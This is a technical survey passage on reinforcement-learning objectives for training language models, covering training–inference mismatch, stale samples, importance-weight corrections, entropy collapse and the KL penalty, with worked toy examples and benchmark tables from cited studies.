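Labs that publish training reports use different losses. In reports from 2025, DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, Moonshot AI used a regression loss for Kimi k1.5, and MiniMax used CISPO for M1. Khatri and colleagues describe the recipe for Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, as similar to DAPO's. The Qwen team switched from GRPO with recorded routing to GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models as of July 2025. By November, it was using SAPO for Qwen3-VL, which also handles images.

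A developer's adoption of a loss shows that the loss can work at scale in that developer's system, but it is weaker evidence that the loss beats the alternatives. Gao and colleagues compared SAPO with GSPO and GRPO on a preliminary version of one Qwen3-VL model, and SAPO scored higher with equal computation. For M1, the comparison between losses used a different, much smaller model than the one MiniMax released.

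Researchers continued to use GSPO after Qwen's change. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of different tasks, uses it at every stage, citing the high variance of token ratios over long interactions.

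## When the samples come from a different policy

All of these objectives divide by the old policy's probability of a token, which assumes that the old policy sampled the token with that probability. This assumption can fail because of staleness, where the parameters have changed since the model generated the response, or because of training–inference mismatch, where the generation and training software compute different probabilities from the same parameters.

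Methods that speed up training also make the samples stale, meaning they come from an older version of the policy. The longest response determines how long generation takes, and adding hardware does not shorten that time, so trainers generate a large batch and split it into several updates. Every update after the first then uses stale samples. Asynchronous systems keep generating while the parameters change, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

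Zheng and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two effects. They write μ_old for the probability that the generation software used and π_old for the probability that the training software computes from the same parameters:

π_θ / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_θ / π_old)

Suppose the generation software assigns a token a probability of 0.50, the training software assigns it 0.40, and later updates raise the training software's value to 0.50. The mismatch factor is 0.8 and the staleness factor is 1.25. Their product is 1, so the total ratio does not show that training has raised the token's probability by a quarter.

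### Why two programs disagree about the same model

Developers usually generate text with programs such as vLLM or SGLang and train with others, such as FSDP or Megatron. These programs add up the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, has no number between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Even a single program may change the order when it handles a different number of responses at once.

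In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting differences in log-probability while training Qwen3-1.7B. The average was small, but the largest in a batch could be close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

Mixture-of-experts models have larger differences because a small rounding error can change which experts a layer selects. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the differences in an ordinary model were about as large as rounding would explain. A mixture-of-experts model also had a long tail of much larger differences, and the tail grew with the number of layers at which the two programs chose different experts.

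*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several media as tokens, gives an extreme example of this mismatch. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in generation but only 0.01 in training, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001. The LongCat team attributes collapse to responses with a few such tokens, or even one, and filters those responses out. The main evidence is that the number of affected responses rose together with entropy and the gradient norm, but this doesn't show which rose first.

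### How small differences add up

Even a small average log-ratio of 0.001 per token adds up to 10 over 10,000 tokens, so the ratio for the whole response is exp(10), or about 22,000.

The usual justification for token-level weights relies on an approximation that can fail for long responses. Zheng and colleagues write each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t, so the ratio for the response is the product of these terms. If each δ_t is small and their sum is also small, the product is close to 1 + Σδ_t, and replacing it with this sum gives the token-level surrogate objective. With δ_t = 0.001 at every token, the approximation gives 1.1 for 100 tokens, and the exact product is 1.105. For 10,000 tokens, the approximation gives 11, and the exact product is about 22,000.

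Weighting each response by its full ratio would remove this bias but add enormous variance. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, the average squared weight was already about 21,000. Token-level weights leave some bias but produce much less noise.

Token-level weights can still work when the ratio for the whole response is far from 1, because a large offset does little harm if it is unrelated to the gradient. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports experiments in which the generation software used 8-bit numbers and the log-ratios of long responses added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,300. After a token-level correction, the remaining error in the gradient was no larger than the gradient's ordinary noise.

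### Separating the sampling policy from the anchor

A program can get the denominator of the ratio by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software or by reusing the ones that the generation software logged, but each method introduces an error.

In the example above, recomputing gives a ratio of 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. If the advantage is positive, PPO's clip correctly removes the gradient, because training has already raised the probability by more than 20%. But this ratio doesn't account for how often the generation software produces the tokens that keep their gradient. Using the logged probability instead gives a ratio of 1, which corrects for the sampling but lets training raise the token's probability further. Before any update, the logged ratio would already have been 0.8, at the edge of the clipping interval.

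The solution is to use both. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed separating the sampling policy from the policy that anchors the trust region in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2022). Zheng and colleagues follow them, with the gradient

E[Σ_t M_t × (π_θ / μ_old) × A × ∇log π_θ]

where the average is over responses from the generation software. The mask M_t applies PPO's clipping rule to π_θ/π_old, while the weight uses the logged probability. In the example, the weight is 1 and, with a limit of 1.2, the mask removes the token if its advantage is positive.

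### Truncating weights and masking tokens

The mismatch factor k = π_old/μ_old is occasionally very large, so most corrections limit it. Truncated importance sampling, or TIS, replaces k with min(k, C) for a fixed cap C. IcePop, from the Ling team, drops any token whose k lies outside a set interval. Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling, or CIS, which uses the cap

1 + λ × (1 − π_old)

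with λ = 2.3. This limits how far apart the two programs' odds for the token can be, to a factor of 3.3, whereas TIS limits the ratio of their probabilities. Tripling the odds of a rare token nearly triples its probability, but tripling the odds of a token at 0.9 only raises its probability to 0.96. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore acts mostly on unlikely tokens.

| Probability in generation | Probability in training | k | TIS, cap of 2 | Masking outside 0.5 to 2 | CIS |
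|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

The last row shows the kind of token that worried the LongCat team. Importance weighting reduces its influence to one fortieth even without a mask, but a program that recomputes the old probabilities and leaves out k gives it full weight.

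Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, with three runs for each combination of model and correction. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
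| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap on the response's weight | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Masking of whole responses | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS has the highest average for every model, but it leads IcePop by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and repeated runs of these two methods varied by about as much. The evidence that some correction helps is stronger for the smallest model, where CIS and IcePop gain more than 3 points. For the other two models, most gains are around 1 point or less.

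Two failed variants on the smallest model are more informative than the ranking. Lowering the cap to 1.13 made TIS truncate about as many tokens as CIS, but average accuracy fell to 8.9, with large differences between runs. Which tokens are truncated therefore matters more than how many. Adding a floor under small weights to CIS reduced accuracy to 6.0. This supports the earlier suspicion that a floor contributed to CISPO's collapse in *ARLArena*, although that floor applied to a different ratio.

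### Masking whole responses

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, keeps GRPO but drops some responses entirely. A response with T tokens contributes nothing to the policy gradient if its advantage is negative and

(1/T) × Σ_t log(μ_old / π_θ) > δ

The formula uses the logged probabilities, so it covers both staleness and mismatch. DeepSeek masks only failed responses, on the reasoning that a model learns most from its own mistakes but can be misled by mistakes it would no longer make. This choice fits the LGPO and DPPO experiments, where lowering the probability of tokens caused most of the harm. DeepSeek reports that the mask improved stability in some training scenarios but gives no numbers.

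Because the formula averages over tokens, it can't reliably catch the problem that the LongCat team describes. A token whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.01 adds 3.7 to the sum, but in a response of 10,000 tokens, this raises the average by less than 0.0004. A mask based on the average finds responses that have drifted as a whole, but finding single bad tokens requires checking each token separately.

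Zhong and colleagues tested this combination on Qwen3-1.7B, truncating the token weights and rejecting responses whose total mismatch was too large. The learning curve stayed close to that of a run without mismatch, closer than when they only rejected responses. Rejection worked better when they measured π_old/μ_old than when they measured π_θ/μ_old, which mixes the mismatch with the movement that PPO's clip already limits.

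### Why staleness needs a different correction

Subtracting a baseline is harmless on fresh samples because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. The average is no longer zero when the samples come from another policy. Suppose the toy model's sampler still has the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while the current policy has moved to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The average gradient over the sampler's responses is then (0.1, −0.1, 0). If every response had the same advantage, the advantages would contain no information about which response is better, but training would still move the policy back towards the sampler if that advantage were positive and further away if it were negative.

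Importance weighting removes this drift if the weights are not truncated. Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced in 2026, removes it by subtracting the sampler's average gradient at each position. Li, Zhou and Lan compared the two methods by training Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown puzzle for 40 steps. They tested one sampler that used the current parameters in 8-bit precision and another that kept the initial parameters throughout in 16-bit precision. Distance in the table is the KL divergence from a model trained on fresh samples, divided by the KL divergence between two such models.

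| Correction | 8-bit sampler: distance | Accuracy (%) | Stale sampler: distance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 |
| PPO, anchored to the policy before each batch | 14.3 | 26.2 | 699 | 0.0 |
| Token weights, cap of 2 | 0.7 | 43.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 0.8 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Token weights and centering | 1.1 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 |

Accuracy was 46.5% with fresh samples and 8.2% for the untrained model. Score centering fully repaired the damage from 8-bit numbers but did badly with the stale sampler. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to how the two errors develop. The numerical error stayed at about 0.02 per token because it hardly depends on the updates. Staleness comes from the updates, so any bias left by a correction widens the next gap between the trainer and the sampler, which in turn increases the bias.

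PPO's poor result shows why the choice of anchor matters in asynchronous training. This version of PPO measured movement from the parameters at the start of each batch, so its ratio left out the updates made since the sampler's last refresh. Clipping therefore didn't limit how far the policy could move over many batches. The anchor has to be the version of the model that generated the response, but computing its probabilities with the training software requires keeping those older parameters and running an extra forward pass.

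Importance weights also fail once the policy has moved too far. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the average squared weight passed 2 at step 11, so the weighted tokens were equivalent to less than half as many unweighted ones. From then on, the run diverged from the one trained on fresh samples, and it ended at 0.5% accuracy. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose copying the current parameters to the sampler whenever the average squared weight passes 2. Together with centering and a correctly anchored clip, this reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% on fresh samples, and needed only one refresh in each 40-step run.

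Without the refresh, two of the three runs collapsed, although their divergence still looked normal when measured on the stale sampler's responses. Most of the change was in tokens that the initial model almost never generates, and token-level weights can't correct for text that the sampler never generates. The test makes the bias of token-level weights visible, but it is extreme, since ScaleRL allowed samples to be at most eight updates old. The test also used small models and plain SGD.

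### Using the same experts and the same vocabulary

A program can remove part of a mismatch instead of correcting for it. Routing replay records which experts the model used for each token and makes it use them again during training. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two versions. R2 replays the experts the training software selects with the old parameters, so it reduces only the effect of staleness. R3 replays the experts the generation software selected, so it also reduces the mismatch.

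One drawback of replay is that it trains the model with experts the model might not select by itself. R2 avoids this in the first update on a batch, when the old and current parameters are the same, but R3 does not.

To see which effect is larger, Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems. They deliberately made the mismatch large by generating text with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones. Each update used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and they capped the token weights at 5.

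With one update per batch, R3 reduced the measured mismatch but did not improve performance. With two or four updates per batch, training without replay collapsed early, as did training without clipping. R2 performed better than R3 with two updates, but worse with four and eight, where it eventually became unstable.

DeepSeek has used a form of R3, which it calls Keep Routing, since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025. DeepSeek reports that the technique is crucial for stability. This is compatible with the finding that R3 doesn't help on fresh samples, because DeepSeek makes several updates per batch.

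DeepSeek applies the same idea to the vocabulary. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens at each position and scales up their probabilities to sum to 1. If it removes 10% of the probability, each remaining token is 11% more likely in generation than in training. DeepSeek therefore records which tokens were kept and applies the same restriction during training, so both sets of probabilities cover the same tokens.

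### Higher precision and exact agreement

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to use FP16 instead of bfloat16. FP16 stores three more binary digits of each number, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller, but it covers a narrower range of values. Qi and colleagues reported in 2025 that FP16 makes training more stable. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, however, it raised average accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.3 points over no correction. This may be because they tested mixture-of-experts models, in which even the smaller rounding errors can make the two programs choose different experts.

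Zhong and colleagues built a generation program, VeXact, whose probabilities match those of the training software to the last bit. VeXact and the training software use the same model code and always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Fixing the order makes generation slower, so VeXact serves mainly as a reference for experiments.

### Does mismatch cause collapse?

VeXact provides the most direct test. Zhong and colleagues trained models with plain REINFORCE and one update per batch, changing only the program that generated the samples. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534.

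GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B gave a similar result. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped to nearly zero. With logged probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but not to zero. In the recomputed run, the divergence between the current and old policies looked normal during the early decline because both probabilities came from the training software. Detecting a mismatch requires comparing the training software's probabilities with the logged ones.

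Zhong and colleagues also suggest that the decline with logged probabilities happens because updates improve the model as the training software computes it but not as the generation software runs it. In a small test, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact. The zero is unlikely to hold in general, because responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one token often lowers that of another even when the gradient is exact.

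Zheng and colleagues' experiments also suggest that mismatch is a cause. When they made one update per batch, the weight corrected only for mismatch, and training collapsed quickly without it. Adding R3 reduced the mismatch but did not prevent this collapse. Elsewhere, they say only that a sharp rise in mismatch often accompanies instability.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues argue that mismatch is mainly a problem of optimisation. They found that it grew during training, and that lowering the learning rate kept it at a safe level and prevented collapse. Li, Zhou and Lan found a nearly constant numerical error, but their runs lasted only 40 steps because they wanted to take measurements before any collapse. The error may well stay constant at first and grow once training has pushed the model into an unusual state.

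The evidence is consistent with both sides being partly right. Removing the mismatch prevented collapse in Zhong and colleagues' runs, so the mismatch was a cause there. But it isn't sufficient, because a lower learning rate prevented collapse even though the mismatch remained, and Yu and colleagues' uncorrected runs ended up performing slightly better than their starting models. The sharp rise in mismatch just before a collapse may be a result of the instability, even if a smaller mismatch helped start it. Training the same model at several learning rates, with and without VeXact, would show how much the learning rate and the mismatch each contribute.

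## Loss of randomness during training

Training can also stall even when every update is stable, because the model's responses to a prompt become too similar to learn from. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models on mathematics and code for 2,400 updates, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. Researchers call a rapid fall in entropy to near zero "entropy collapse".

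### Why probability concentrates

A policy gradient moves probability towards responses that score above average, so if one response is best, the policy eventually gives it nearly all the probability. It also favours correct responses that are already common. Suppose that in the toy example A and B are correct and C is wrong. The expected reward is 0.9, and the exact gradient is 0.06 for A's logit, 0.03 for B's and −0.09 for C's. A's logit rises twice as fast as B's, although the two answers are equally good. (The natural gradient raises both equally.) Sampling strengthens this effect, because a group that contains A but not B can reinforce only A.

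Losing randomness eventually ends learning on a prompt, because when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero. This only wastes computation if the responses are all correct, since the model can already solve the prompt. The model still needs to improve if they are all wrong, but the group provides no signal towards a better answer.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the wasted computation with dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps the gradient from getting noisier as more prompts stop contributing to it, but it doesn't help the model with the problems it always gets wrong.

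### How one step changes entropy

If the next token's probabilities change by small amounts dπ(k), its entropy H = −Σ π(k) × log π(k) changes by −Σ dπ(k) × log π(k). The other term in the derivative, −Σ dπ(k), is zero because the changes cancel out. For a softmax policy, changing the logits by Δz changes each probability by about π(k) × (Δz_k − Δz̄), where Δz̄ is the average change weighted by probability. Substituting this gives

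ΔH ≈ −Σ π(k) × (Δz_k − Δz̄) × log π(k) = −Cov(log π, Δz)

A natural-gradient step adds η × A to each logit, so

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, A)

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have the higher advantages, and rises when rare tokens do.

Cui and colleagues state the result in this form for the natural gradient. For an ordinary policy gradient, they replace A with π × A, because that gradient includes the probability π as a factor. Both versions assume that every token in every context has its own logit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula that also accounts for parameters shared between tokens.

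The toy example confirms the formula. When B is correct, the covariance is −0.092, so the formula predicts that a natural-gradient step with η = 0.1 will raise entropy by 0.009. The exact increase is 0.008. If A were correct instead, the covariance would be +0.232, and entropy would fall by 0.024, compared with a predicted 0.023. Even when B is correct, entropy starts to fall once B becomes the most likely answer.

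To test the theory on a real model, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per rollout. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve resembled the rate at which entropy fell. Because the trends were only similar and the experiment divided the log-probabilities by response length, the abstract's claim of an exact match is too strong. Covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's preferred answers are more often right.

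### Positive and negative advantages

The sign of the advantage alone doesn't determine whether a sample raises or lowers entropy. The table shows one ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on a single sample from the toy policy, whose initial entropy is 0.898.

| Sampled response | Entropy after an advantage of +0.3 | Entropy after an advantage of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, probability 0.6 | 0.854 | 0.934 |
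| C, probability 0.1 | 0.969 | 0.828 |

Rewarding a common response concentrates the policy, and so does penalising a rare one. *Back to Basics: Revisiting Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which penalising only wrong responses made solutions more diverse. Based on the table, this should work best when the model's mistakes are common, because penalising a rare mistake mostly returns probability to the answers the model already prefers.

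### How the clip's limits affect entropy

PPO's symmetric clip contributes to the loss of entropy because it mostly blocks increases in the probability of rare tokens, which would have raised entropy. With a clip limit of 0.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 loses its gradient for further increases above 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1 without being clipped.

DAPO's remedy, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let updates push rare tokens towards zero probability. With the higher upper limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128 after one rollout instead of 0.012, and this small difference compounds. If every rollout took the token exactly to its limit, it would reach 0.5 in 16 rollouts instead of 22.

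The team tested its changes by adding them one after another to GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition.

| Configuration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + averaging over tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Clip-Higher visibly raised entropy but added only 2 points on AIME, while dynamic sampling added 8. Each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added, and AIME has only 30 problems. Averaging 32 attempts per problem reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the variation between training runs. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that Clip-Higher by itself improves the score.

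Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the upper limit, which clips updates with positive advantages, lowers entropy, while the lower limit, which clips those with negative advantages, raises it. The table above suggests that this is because rare tokens reach both limits first, so the upper limit blocks rewards for them and the lower limit blocks penalties. According to Li and colleagues, whose BandPO adapts the limits to each token, the upper limit has the stronger effect when the two limits are equal, and entropy falls even with random rewards. Random rewards contain nothing to learn, so this fall in entropy cannot be a sign of progress.

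In the BandPO experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, about 20% of all clipping under GRPO applied to probability increases for tokens with probabilities below 0.2. That share was 60% during the first 50 steps, when entropy collapsed. BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall but almost never clipped these increases, and it ended with an entropy of around 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO.

Petrenko and colleagues argue that clipping also protects entropy, because it keeps the new entropy between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high times the old one. The bound is correct if every token's ratio stays inside the clipping interval, but clipping doesn't ensure this, as the earlier example with a ratio of 0.68 showed. The bound is also loose, since it would allow entropy to fall by 20% per rollout, to about 1% of its initial value after 20 rollouts.

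They also found that rounding log-probabilities to bfloat16 made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, which has the opposite effect to Clip-Higher. They attribute this to an upward bias in the rounded ratio. The bias exists, but it averages less than 0.01% of the ratio for a token with a probability of 1%, so it seems too small to be the whole explanation. Computing the ratio in full precision avoids the problem, whatever the cause.

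### Entropy bonuses

The traditional way to keep a policy random is to add α × H to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α is a coefficient. Cui and colleagues found α hard to tune. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines.

An entropy bonus rewards randomness of any kind. It is largest when all tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, even though nearly all of them are wrong in most contexts. The DAPO team associates excessive entropy with gibberish and repetition. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an adaptive version that changes the coefficient α during training to keep entropy above a threshold. This makes α easier to set, but the bonus still doesn't distinguish useful alternatives from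 nonsense.

### Restraining only high-covariance tokens

Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act on very few tokens. Both subtract the batch averages from each token's log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two differences. Clip-Cov removes the gradient of 0.02% of the tokens in the batch, chosen at random from those whose product is between 1 and 5. KL-Cov penalises divergence from the old policy on the tokens with the highest products, which are 0.2% of tokens for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model.

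At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the product averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 overall. These top tokens are probably rare tokens in failed responses rather than likely tokens with high advantages. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so it can be above the batch average by no more than roughly the entropy per token, which *Revisiting Entropy* gives as 0.37 for a model before training. Even with an advantage of 2.65, which a response gets when it is the only success in eight, the product would be only about 1. A token with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of −1 has a product of about 6.5. Clip-Cov therefore probably works mainly by sparing rare tokens from further penalties, which agrees with Park and colleagues' finding about the lower limit.

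The next table gives the mean score across seven mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores because the paper's averages don't quite match them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

The gains on the larger model are substantial. However, Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on the AMC competition with both models, which contradicts the paper's claim of gains on every benchmark.

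Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report on training an agent, reports that Clip-Cov controlled entropy after other attempts had failed, letting it decline slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. But when Li, Goncharova and colleagues ran KL-Cov's original code on Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 27.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for GRPO, and training was sometimes unstable.

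### Several attempts per problem

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, shows whether a model has lost useful alternatives. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts, so its pass@32 is 97%. If training makes it always right on half the problems and always wrong on the others, pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but pass@32 falls from 97% to 50%.

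Li, Goncharova and colleagues measured both on six mathematics benchmarks. Their method, ProGRPO, reduces the advantage of responses in which the model is very confident. It measures that confidence on only the least certain fifth of the tokens. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@32.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ProGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6, 57.1 | 37.6, 54.7 | 43.3, 68.5 |
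| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2, 62.9 | 47.9, 63.1 | 52.7, 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.3, 77.3 | 49.4, 76.1 | 58.3, 78.3 |

GRPO doubled the 32B model's accuracy without raising its pass@32, and slightly lowered average pass@32 for the other two models. The loss was larger on OlympiadBench, where the 7B model's pass@32 fell from 63.1 to 53.6. ProGRPO improved both measures for all three models, so a model can become more accurate without losing alternative solutions. The listed training settings include an upper clipping limit of 1.28. If the GRPO baseline also used this limit, Clip-Higher wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

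The benefit of looser limits varies between models. In the BandPO experiments, average pass@32 on the 3B model was 32.6 with GRPO, 40.6 with Clip-Higher and 42.0 with BandPO. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all three scores were between 66.7 and 67.1.

### When lower entropy is harmless

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R followed entropy closely in runs without entropy control:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

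where a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. From the first 36 steps, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point on average. They conclude that the policy trades entropy for performance, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. The curve is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned what it can from its training problems would also have low entropy and level accuracy.

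Petrenko and colleagues report a correlation between test accuracy and the entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint, but this evidence has a similar weakness. Accumulated entropy can only grow during a run, and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would be correlated even if entropy had no effect. Their comparison between algorithms is better evidence. On AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, algorithms whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse than those that kept it steady.

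Some loss of entropy is part of learning. Petrenko and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening an uncertain policy around correct actions directly raises the expected reward. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on 3B and 7B models and found that their benchmark ranking did not follow their entropy. With a method called GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet the models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A model with low entropy can therefore still solve many problems, though the low entropy may have lowered its score, since the 7B model reached 77.2% with DAPO. DAPO had a lower pass@64 than KL-Cov, at 92.6% against 94.0%.

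Keeping entropy high doesn't guarantee that a model keeps learning. In the same study, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses reached the length limit, and nearly all of them failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from.

Low entropy can mean that a model has settled on right answers or on wrong ones. The share of prompts on which every response fails can distinguish the two cases, especially if the model used to solve some of those prompts. A pass@k below its value before training is another sign of harm. The most direct test is to train the model further on something new. Petrenko and colleagues report that models trained with their entropy controls remained able to learn in a new environment.

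## The KL penalty towards the starting model

Trust regions and clipping limit how far a policy moves on each batch, but many small steps can still take it far from where it started. The KL penalty applies to the policy's total distance from the reference policy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), developers hope the penalty will preserve the reference's fluency, its ability to follow instructions and its tendency to give reasonable responses.

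### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

J_β(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 2 needs an expected reward 0.2 higher than the reference's to score equally well. Only the size of β relative to the rewards matters, which is why *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the ratio of the two.

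This is the same problem as the ideal penalised step from earlier, with the reference policy in place of the old one, so the solution has the same form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) credits the result for language models to Korbak and colleagues (2022). The table applies it to the toy example, in which only B is correct.

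| β | Factor on B's odds | Best policy (A, B, C) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.502, 0.414, 0.084 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.396, 0.538, 0.066 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.206, 0.760, 0.034 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.0001, 0.9999, 0.00002 | 1.203 |

The divergence levels off because a policy that always answers B has a divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.204. In general, if the reference solves a problem with probability p, some policy always solves it with a divergence of log(1/p), however long the responses are. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this divergence is 4.6. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty for that policy is less than 0.005, while its expected reward is 0.99 higher than the reference's. With right-or-wrong rewards, a small β therefore hardly reduces the accuracy of the best policy on problems that the reference can sometimes solve.

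Even a small β determines which of several equally accurate policies is best. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. If A and B are both correct and the starting model makes A twice as likely as B, the best policy does too, for any positive β. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity* points out that the objective therefore gives no incentive to shift probability from some correct answers to others, even though trained models do become less diverse.

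One reason is that the pull towards this optimum is very weak. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.511, while one that keeps both correct answers in their original proportions has a divergence of 0.105. At β = 0.001, dropping B completely lowers the penalised reward by only 0.0004. *ARMOR* (2026) notes more generally that this form of the divergence penalises a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference, but not for abandoning likely ones.

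The formula also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference, but a language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.001, a correct response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁶ would dominate the optimum, because its factor is about 10⁴³⁴. Training won't find that response, though, because the program will never sample it.

### Stopping early has the same effect in the ideal case

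An ideal step of strength η multiplies the old policy by exp(η × R). After k such steps from the reference, without any penalty towards the reference, the policy is

π_k(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(k × η × R(y)) / Z

This is exactly the penalised optimum with β = 1/(kη). Ten steps with η = 0.1 give B a probability of 0.538, the same as β = 1, and twenty steps give 0.760, the same as β = 0.5. In this idealised setting, stopping after k steps produces the same model as training to convergence with the matching β.

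Real training departs from the conditions for this equivalence, which are exact rewards for every response, a separately adjustable probability for each response, and natural-gradient steps. One ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes the toy policy to (0.518, 0.382, 0.100). A is then 5.2 times as likely as C, whereas every penalised optimum keeps the original ratio of 6. Still, the result suggests that a fair test of a penalty should compare it with training for less time.

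### A fixed anchor and a moving one

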